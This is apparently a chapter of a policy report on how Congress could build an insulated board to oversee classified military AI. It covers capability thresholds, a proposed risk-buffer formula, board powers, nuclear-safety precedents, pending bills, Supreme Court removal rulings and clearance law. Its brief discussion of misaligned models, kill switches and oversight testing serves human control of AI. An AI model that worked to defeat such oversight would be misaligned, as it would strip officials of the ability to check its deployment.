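The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold by computing power instead, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would review that figure at least every two years. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. The July text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, which protects small developers from a regulator that wants to extend its reach. But as training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and officials could not bring it under the Act without a new law.

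Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. An expert board would decide which capabilities qualify and periodically reassess the tests. This is closer to the Bank of England's arrangement, since Congress would describe the danger and let experts choose how to measure it, though without giving them a number.

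A more elaborate proposal is modelled on bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international rules known as Basel III required banks to fund more of their risky lending with shareholders' money, and let regulators raise the requirement during a credit boom. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the idea to the systems that AI laboratories run internally. Instead of holding more capital, laboratories would take precautions such as more testing time, independent audits and isolation from other networks, with greater precautions for riskier systems.

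Three measures determine the size of the buffer. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. A and R run from 0 to 1 and compare the model's autonomy and reach with those of the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if the testers can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they can only send it queries. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

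Requirements would tighten across the industry when capabilities were advancing quickly. A published index would track the pace, and the official in charge would have to respond to it publicly but would make the final decision. If a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance, controls could tighten immediately.

The formula would need changes before a board could use it on military systems. A model on an isolated network has little reach by this measure, even if it helps to aim missiles. Mehta sets a minimum reach score for very capable models, but that minimum would have to be high for a weapon. The autonomy score also falls whenever a more autonomous system appears elsewhere, even though the original model is no safer. Banks have found ways to reduce their measured risk without reducing their real risk, and AI operators would have the same incentive. The weights are still placeholders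 that no pilot has calibrated.

Other parts of the proposal are useful without the formula. Congress could make testing requirements increase automatically as systems improve, and require the board to explain any decision to relax them, even if only to cleared members of Congress. A regulator that has to justify inaction is less likely to let a threshold become outdated.

### From advice to licensing

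A board's powers can range from offering an opinion to controlling every system that enters service. Stronger powers make it harder for an operator to ignore a danger, but using them takes more time and is more likely to interfere with the president's command of the military.

| Power | Effect on the operator | Cost in speed | Conflict with military command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | May ignore the board | Almost none | None |
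| Recommend, with a compulsory reply | Must accept or reject the advice and give reasons | Small, because use can continue | Slight |
| Delay | Must wait for a fixed period | Limited by law | Moderate, less with an emergency exception |
| Veto | Must stop until the board agrees | No fixed limit | Severe in wartime |
| License | Must obtain approval before any use | Every system waits, including safe ones | Severe and continuous |

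How much a military loses by waiting depends on how fast the technology moves. At the pace METR found, time horizons grow by about 14 per cent in 21 days, a third in 45 days and three-quarters in 90 days. A military that waits three months for each new model will usually be using one well behind the best available. It may still be safer with the older model, particularly if its officers know how that model fails.

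Under American law, a major weapon generally cannot move to full-rate production until the Pentagon's director of operational testing has reported on realistic trials to the defence secretary and Congress. The director cannot veto the weapon, and the department can still buy one that did badly, but it must see the results before deciding. A similar rule could cover AI systems, with a short fixed deadline so that the board could not block a system by failing to report.

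A veto and a licence differ mainly in what happens when the board does nothing. If a board with a veto loses its quorum, the number of members it needs to act, systems go into service unchecked, whereas nothing new can go into service if a licensing board loses its quorum. A president who disliked a board with a veto could therefore weaken it by leaving seats empty, but would need a licensing board to keep working for new systems to go into service. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation favours the developer when the evaluator is late, because the evaluator could not block a release and a company could go ahead once the deadline had passed (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

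The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress control of military spending and the power to make rules for the armed forces. Congress could probably refuse to fund untested AI systems, just as it attaches conditions to funding for other weapons. A board's order to switch off a system during a battle would be much harder to defend, because appointed experts would be making an operational decision. This is a strong reason to concentrate the board's powers on the period before a system enters service and to let elected officials authorise emergency use on the record.

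Stopping a system also has to be technically possible. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require them to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company that obeyed such an order for a system that US forces depend on could violate the June memorandum's ban on disabling such systems without prior approval, so Congress would have to specify which rule prevails.

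### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, when safety problems at American weapons plants were coming to light. The Energy Department owned these plants and also judged whether they were safe, and much of their work was secret. The board could advise the energy secretary and demand an answer, but it could not close a plant. Congress did not extend licensing to the weapons plants, although commercial nuclear power stations already needed licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

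The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five seats. The president nominates experts in nuclear safety for staggered five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board reviews the Department of Energy's safety standards and the designs of new plants, and investigates accidents and dangerous practices. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. It does not oversee the navy's reactors.

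The Atomic Energy Act sets the procedure for the board's recommendations. The board sends a draft to the energy secretary, who has 30 days to comment, and then publishes a final version. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. If the secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm it, and the secretary then makes a final decision. Once the secretary accepts a recommendation, the department has 90 days to produce a plan.

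The law also covers conflicts between safety and defence. If the secretary finds that a recommendation would cost too much to carry out, or would stop the department from meeting the military's requirements for nuclear weapons, the secretary must report this to the president and Congress. When the board identifies an imminent or severe threat to public health, it sends its recommendation to the president, who decides. Elected officials and their appointees therefore remain responsible for running the weapons programme, but they cannot quietly ignore a warning.

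The board has issued about 60 recommendations, roughly half of them before 1995, and energy secretaries have accepted most of them at least in part. A 1994 recommendation concerned plutonium and other materials that the department had left in unstable forms when weapons production stopped after the Cold War. The department agreed to deal with them but fell so far behind schedule that the board issued another recommendation about them in 2000. In 2011 the board found that managers at a waste treatment project in Hanford, Washington, were discouraging staff from raising technical concerns. The secretary disputed some of the findings but accepted the recommendation.

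Secretaries do not always accept the board's recommendations. In 2019 the board called for stronger protection against accidents at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The secretary rejected the recommendation, saying the department was already making improvements. The board reaffirmed it but had no power to do more.

In May 2018 the Energy Department tried to narrow the board's work with an internal directive, Order 140.1. It defined public health and safety as the safety of people beyond a site's boundary, which left out the workers inside. It also excluded lower-hazard facilities from the board's oversight, restricted access to documents about pending decisions, and limited what contractors could tell the board directly. The department presented the order as a way to clarify responsibilities and speak with one voice.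 The board objected that the order contradicted its statute, and held public hearings.

Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It amended the law to state that the board's concern for public safety includes workers, and that the board must have prompt and unfettered access to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The department revised its order in 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on working together in 2022. The board could not cancel the order itself. It won because it could explain the dispute in public and Congress was willing to change the law, and even so, getting the law changed took about a year and a half.

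The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) needs three members for a quorum, but departures had left it with two by early 2025. Even a well-drafted procedure for recommendations therefore does not guarantee that a board will be able to use it.

The DNFSB is a good model for how an AI board could challenge the military without commanding it, but Congress would have to change two things. The nuclear timetable is too slow. It allows 30 days for comments, 45 for an answer and 90 for a plan, a total of 165 days, during which AI time horizons would nearly triple on METR's trend. An AI board might need an answer within ten days and the power to delay deployment until it arrived. The DNFSB also relies on publicity, which it can do because much of what it writes about fire protection or ageing buildings is unclassified. An AI board could seldom publish its recommendations in full, so the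 law would have to require that each one go, with the operator's reply, directly to cleared members of Congress.

### What the current proposals would cover

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has proposed a body closer to an expert board than anything in the main bills. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) would give it five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. He would prefer it to be independent but doubts that the Supreme Court would allow this. He suggests that the president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct. No court could enforce the promise, though breaking it might be embarrassing.

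Sunstein's proposed commission could investigate, make rules, demand reports from companies and fine them. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He leaves open whether it should license models. Its first report on AI risks, due within 90 days, might have a classified version, and the commission might have to consult the defence secretary on some matters. Sunstein describes his notes as tentative. They do not give the commission authority over the government's own systems.

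*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the newest bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors published on 2 December (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text*, 2026).

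| Bill | Who checks models | What the government may block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private organisations | Development, release or internal use, when catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Any release that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of unacceptably dangerous models, with separate emergency powers to halt them |

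The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes in detail the emergency power in the July version of FRONTIER. A private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

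This resembles a temporary veto. The safeguards against misuse are good, but the threshold for using the veto is high. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that repeatedly misidentified targets and killed a few people each time might never meet that threshold.

MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. It would have models tested before companies use them internally, and let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the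 bill's sponsors, describes its emergency authority as a targeted power for "serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow 32-fold over that period.

None of the three proposals would put an insulated board in charge. In the July text of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary who runs the scheme, and the secretary alone decides on emergency orders. SAFE AI also gives the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, the power to block releases. This may be acceptable for regulating companies, since the secretary can answer to Congress for the decision, but it is much less reassuring when the system belongs to another part of the same administration.

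The bills also apply mainly to companies. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A company that trained a model for the Pentagon would still have duties under the bill, but the Pentagon's lawful use of its copy could not justify an emergency order. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR and SAFE AI likewise place duties on developers.

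The board in Warner's U.S. Senate bill is the only one of these bodies whose members would routinely hold top secret clearances, but it would have very little power. It would sit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, design evaluations and recommend good practice. Companies would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill gives neither the NSA nor the board the right to stop the release, and any agency could still withhold particular secrets from board members.

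To cover classified systems, Congress would have to define the agencies running them as operators and give those agencies their own duties. If FRONTIER passed in its July form, Congress would also have to rewrite the clause that makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause could prevent a new board from delaying a system when delay mattered most.

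## Appointing members and protecting them from dismissal

A board that can delay a system the military wants will make enemies inside the government. Taking away its powers would require a new law, so they may try to replace its members instead. Congress can slow this down by giving members long terms that end in different years. Since June 2026, however, Congress has had much less power to stop a president from dismissing members early.

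### The arithmetic of staggered terms

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, with one ending every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two seats in four years and would not have appointed a majority until late in a second term.

If terms are evenly spaced and members complete them, the share of a board that a president can fill in four years is four divided by the length of a term in years, however many seats the board has. Terms must therefore last more than eight years to keep a one-term president from choosing half the members. Many American boards have shorter terms, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews secret counterterrorism programmes.

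| Board | Seats | Term | Seats filled in four years | Longest wait for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 7 | 14 years | 2 | 8 years |
| FTC | 5 | 7 years | 2.9 | 4.2 years |
| PCLOB | 5 | 6 years | 3.3 | 3.6 years |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | 5 | 5 years | 4 | 3 years |
| Possible AI board | 5 | 10 years | 2 | 6 years |

Fed governors rarely stay for 14 years. Eight terms ended between January 2009 and January 2025, but Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden appointed 15 new governors. On a board of seven, this implies that governors served about seven and a half years on average, or somewhat less after allowing for vacancies. Obama alone filled five seats in his first four years.

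When a Federal Reserve governor leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of the term. This keeps the schedule of expiring terms unchanged but still gives the president an extra appointment. Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025, about six months before her term ended, and Trump gave the seat to Stephen Miran, who chaired his Council of Economic Advisers.

An AI board would probably lose members faster than the Fed does, because companies pay AI specialists so well. If members of a five-seat board had 14-year terms but left after five years on average, a president would fill four seats in four years. With eight-year terms that members completed, the president would fill only two or three. Very long terms also suit AI badly because the field changes quickly. A member finishing a ten-year term today would have joined before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current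 language models. Ten years is still a reasonable compromise if the staff keep up with the technology. The terms should not be renewable, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

### Party balance and outside nominations

Like the nuclear safety board, the FTC and PCLOB allow no more than three of their five members to come from one party. The Fed has no such rule. Party balance is useful on a secret board because a member from the opposition can warn cleared members of Congress about problems the majority would rather ignore. But an engineer's party is a poor predictor of their views on AI testing, and a president can look for a compliant member of the other party. Congress tried to prevent this on PCLOB by requiring the president to consult the other party's congressional leaders before filling its seats.

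Congress could go further and require four votes out of five for important decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that a supermajority rule forces the president's party to win over someone from the minority, but may leave an agency unable to act. Under a four-vote rule, two members of an AI board could block a warning about a dangerous system. It would be safer to let a simple majority issue reports and to let any member send a dissent to Congress.

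Outside bodies can also help to choose members. When the post of Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, falls vacant, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three names to the president. Congress could ask the National Academies of Sciences to do the same for an AI board. Under the Constitution, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, so the list probably could not bind the president, though ignoring it would invite questions at the confirmation hearing. Leading AI researchers often have ties to AI companies, so the people drawing up the list would need to disclose any such ties.

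### Legal protection and actual independence

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries and counted how often governors changed. In industrial countries, inflation tended to be lower where central banks had stronger legal protection. In developing countries, legal protection predicted little about inflation, but inflation tended to be higher where governors changed more often. Argentina changed its governor almost every year. Cukierman and colleagues regarded a typical tenure shorter than the electoral cycle of about four or five years as a sign of political control.

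Turnover is an imperfect measure because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. It also includes ordinary retirements, which Bolhuis and colleagues' later count of politically motivated changes excludes.

Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, found that regulatory agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice, though the law was only part of the explanation. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied more than 700 senior appointments in 16 western European countries and found that the more independent an agency was in law, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party. Ministers who cannot direct an agency later have more reason to install someone they trust at the start. Protection from dismissal may therefore achieve little unless Congress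 also controls who is appointed.

Custom can sometimes protect board members from dismissal when the law does not. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in June that the Securities and Exchange Commission's statute does not formally protect its members from dismissal, yet presidents had generally treated them as if it did. That custom depended on a widespread belief that the Constitution allowed such protection, and the Supreme Court has now rejected that belief for most agencies.

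### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and struck down FTC members' protection from dismissal.

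Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who carry out the law are using the president's power. He argued that the president answers to voters for what these officials do and must therefore be able to remove them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal.

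Roberts described an agency as exercising executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A board for classified AI would deal mostly with government agencies, but if it could delay deployment, its members would probably still lose their protection from dismissal. An order to keep a weapon out of service interferes with the president's authority more directly than a fine on a company does.

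Roberts left open the possibility of protecting members of bodies with weaker powers from dismissal. He cited an earlier ruling that work "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply assist Congress in making laws. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part, so it had five votes. The three dissenters would presumably accept protection for an investigative body too, since they would have upheld it for the FTC. But the Court did not decide what form such a body could take.

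Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves removal largely to Congress and the president, who had relied on the 1935 ruling to create dozens of agencies. She also warned that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC, and can shrink a board until only its chair remains. This seriously undermines calculations based on term lengths, which hold only if members can finish their terms.

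Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. Congress had given agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes on the assumption that the agencies would be independent, and presidents now control those powers. He noted that a president could veto any law that took the powers back. Congress should therefore assume that the president may come to control any power it gives an AI board in the executive branch.

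### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court allowed Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, to stay in office while she challenges her dismissal (*Trump v. Cook*, 2026). Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Roberts wrote for the five-to-four majority, which included Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

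The ruling set out what the Fed's protection requires but did not settle whether Cook had done anything wrong. Courts can review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, and these must meet a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's duties. Before dismissal, the governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Trump's social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet this requirement.

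Roberts justified the exception with history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that presidents could not fully control, and he saw the Fed as their successor. The dissenters attacked this from different directions:

- Thomas considered the Fed's protection unconstitutional. He argued that the early banks had no government power, whereas the Fed regulates much of the economy.
- Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought the Court had decided too much at an early stage and would have let the dismissal take effect.
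- Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that nobody had asked the Court to decide whether the protection was constitutional. She also asked how history could support both the strict rule in *Slaughter* and an exception to it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may now need a precedent from the founding era to qualify for an exception. It would be hard to find one for an AI board. Perhaps the closest is the House of Representatives' 1792 inquiry into General Arthur St. Clair's defeat by a Native American confederacy, for which President Washington handed over papers. That is a good precedent for Congress investigating a military failure, but not for an independent board within the executive branch.

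Placing the AI board inside the Fed might not bring it under the Fed's exception. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the ruling did not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". No such law was before the Court, so the footnote does not quite prohibit one, but testing military AI is very remote from setting interest rates. The Fed would have a stronger case for examining AI that banks use. Even then, Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* treats how far the exception covers the Fed's work beyond monetary policy as an open question.

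The move could also harm the Fed. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that the Fed's independence depends partly on support from members of Congress and financial markets. The Fed could lose some of that support in a dispute over a secret weapon.

Cook's experience since June shows how weak the right to a hearing may be. Over the summer, the White House told her that Trump was again considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. It then set up a committee of inquiry made up of Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported in November. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

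Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) had anticipated something like this, warning that a president might find a pretext for dismissal and have loyalists run the process. Courts could still reject the result, so Cook remains better protected than almost any other senior official. If Congress ever manages to protect an AI board's members in the same way, it should define the grounds for dismissal and have retired judges establish the facts. The judges would need security clearances, since some evidence about a member's conduct might be secret.

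### Dismissals at PCLOB and the election commission

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a closer precedent for an AI board than the Fed or the FTC, because its members review secret programmes and can only advise and report. In January 2025, Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. That left one member, Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum. The board could no longer open investigations or issue reports in its own name, although its staff could continue some existing work.

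Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law gives members six-year terms but does not state when a president may dismiss them. In 2007 Congress deleted a clause that let members serve at the president's pleasure, but did not add an explicit protection against dismissal. In May 2025 a federal district judge ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, reasoning that the board could not do its job if the president could fire its members at will. The government appealed. The case was still pending in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to protect the board and warned that the case could affect other agencies.

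The two June rulings support arguments on both sides. PCLOB has no power to make rules or punish anyone, so it has a strong claim to the possible exception that Roberts left for investigative bodies. But he wrote in *Cook* that a fixed term without protection from dismissal limits how long someone may serve but does not guarantee that they can serve that long. If PCLOB's former members lose for that reason, Congress could avoid the problem by stating the protection in an AI statute. That would not help if they lose because the president must control even advisers within the executive branch.

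Members of boards with few powers of compulsion are also vulnerable to dismissal in practice. Within two weeks of *Slaughter*, Trump had removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that issues voluntary standards for voting machines and runs a programme to certify them. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) examines the consequences. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that career staff could keep daily operations going, but that the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards. Without members, an AI board's staff might be able to rerun old tests but not adopt new ones, so its tests would soon be out of date.

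Congress could reduce the damage by letting members stay until their successors take office, as Fed governors do. This helps when a president leaves expired seats empty, but not when a president fires members. The law could also let staff continue inspections and report directly to Congress whenever the board lacks a quorum, but it would have to do so explicitly. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the five-seat National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases with only two members.

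### What Congress can still do

The simplest response to *Slaughter* is a board that investigates and advises but gives no orders, with an explicit rule that the president may dismiss members only for cause. This design is legally weak because the Court has mentioned such bodies but never defined them. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone, among the agencies whose independence is now in doubt. An advisory board might also look more executive if it could demand documents from the military.

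Congress could still directly impose a short, fixed wait before deployment as a condition on spending. The wait would end on schedule whatever the board concluded. Extending it whenever the board found a fault would be riskier, because the board's judgment would then bind the executive.

Congress made a similar mistake in a 1985 law on the budget deficit, which had the Comptroller General calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, which only Congress can end early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, and that deciding the cuts was an executive task.

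The Comptroller General can still investigate and report, so Congress could put an AI board in the legislative branch. Party leaders in Congress already appoint all 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises on the security effects of trade with China. A president has no obvious authority to dismiss them. An AI board on this model, with ten-year terms and equal numbers chosen by each party's leaders, probably has the best chance of any American design of holding up in court. But its members could not stop an AI system, and they would depend on the executive branch for security clearances. Congressional leaders might also choose loyal former colleagues over people who understand AI.

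Congress would need to keep the president out of the board's appointments. Shira Perlmutter heads the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, but the president appoints the Librarian. Trump tried to dismiss Perlmutter in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has let her stay during her lawsuit without ruling on whether the dismissal was lawful.

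Making a board private is another way to protect its members from dismissal by the president. FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, chooses its own leaders under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Courts are wary of private groups that exercise public power, so a government agency generally needs final authority over their decisions. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the people who run that agency. The administration could also cut off a private board's access to classified networks without firing anyone.

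Congress might also hope that officials will, by custom, let board members finish a long term. The admiral who directs Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, has an eight-year term. The secretaries of energy and the navy can cut it short, but most directors since Admiral Hyman Rickover retired in 1982 have served for roughly that long. One exception, John Richardson, left after about three years to become head of the navy. But Naval Reactors runs a technical programme that the navy values, whereas an AI board would criticise programmes that other people value. The ten-year term of the FBI director, who often investigates powerful people, is a more worrying precedent. Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, after less than four years, and Christopher Wray left in January 2025 with more than two years remaining, after Trump had announced a replacement.

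A law could at least make dismissal public. Before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a federal agency from within, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. A future court might also find that the notice rule restricts the president too much. The 30 days would still help an AI board, because its members could use the time to send unfinished findings to cleared members of Congress. The law would have to guarantee board members access to secret files until their last day.

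Another unsettled question, according to the Congressional Research Service, concerns "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Older rulings allowed Congress to protect some of them from dismissal. Under those rulings, Congress could have a cabinet secretary appoint the AI board and limit the secretary's power to remove its members. But inferior officers must have a superior who can supervise their work. If that superior were the defense secretary, the board would answer to one of the operators it was meant to check.

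### Protections available abroad

Many other democracies can give an overseer stronger protection because their constitutions do not give the head of government a general right to dismiss officials. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must have been a senior judge, oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance. The prime minister cannot remove the commissioner during a term without a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. But the term is a renewable three years, so a government can wait for it to end. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, has no similar protection.

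The Netherlands gives outsiders a larger part in choosing members of the committee that reviews its intelligence services. A panel that includes the president of the Supreme Court and the national ombudsman draws up a list of candidates, and the lower house of parliament recommends names from that list to the government. An American law could create a similar list, but probably could not require the president to choose from it.

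European Union law gives the strongest protection, because a court outside the national government can enforce it. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, at the request of the bank's governing bodies. The same court protects the governors of national central banks. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, from his duties during a bribery investigation. The court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, which shows that strong protection can also keep a guilty official in office.

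A government can still remove a protected official by abolishing the post. Hungary did this to its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, at the start of 2012, when it replaced his office with a new authority more than two years before his term ended. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law, but by then the head of the new authority had been in office for over two years.

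## Securing access to classified systems

A president who cannot dismiss a board's members, or wants to avoid the publicity of doing so, can leave them in office and withhold the files. The board would still have a quorum but nothing to examine. In the United States, the executive branch can do this by refusing a clearance, by deciding that a cleared person does not need a particular file, or by moving the file into a programme the board does not know about.

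### Clearances, need to know and compartments

President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information sets three conditions for access. An agency head or a delegate must find the person eligible, normally after a background investigation. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Someone in the executive branch must also decide that the person needs that particular information to do authorised government work. Under this "need to know" rule, a top secret clearance does not entitle an expert on Russian submarines to read files about Iran. The rule restricts access far more than the clearance itself, which around four million Americans hold.

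Agencies keep their most sensitive work in compartments, each open only to people who have been added to its access list, or "read in". For a few of the Pentagon's special access programmes, the defence secretary may skip the usual report to congressional committees and tell only their chairs and senior opposition members. Members of an AI board could hold the highest clearance and still not know that a compartment contained a frontier model.

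Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified information because of the office they hold, without a background check. Their staff need clearances, as members of an AI board probably would. The statute governing the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) requires agencies to clear its members quickly, but only as far as existing procedures allow. In 2015 Congress amended the statute to say that it gives PCLOB no right to information about covert action. If an AI law had a similar clause, an agency could deny the board access to a system by using that system in a covert operation.

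### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The leading case on clearances concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the navy denied him a clearance because he had a criminal record, had not disclosed two gun convictions, and had a history of drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears cases from dismissed federal employees.

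In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the navy had followed the proper steps in denying Thomas Egan a security clearance, but not whether the denial was correct. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". He reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about future behaviour, and that outsiders without expertise in protecting secrets cannot second-guess it. The prediction may rest on something other than misconduct, and Blackmun gave the example of a person with close relatives in a hostile country. Many leading AI researchers grew up in China, so an agency could exclude some of the best candidates for an AI board on such routine grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had another motive.

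Blackmun traced the power over secrets to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. But he also wrote that courts hesitate to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress could write different rules. Fisher (2009) argued in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a Law Library of Congress study, that *Egan* was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute, although officials often cite it to support unchecked presidential power. The study covered more than 180 later rulings, according to FAS (2009). Congress therefore has reasonable grounds to set deadlines for clearance decisions, require written reasons and provide an appeal. A law that ordered the president to clear a particular person would be much riskier, especially after *Slaughter*.

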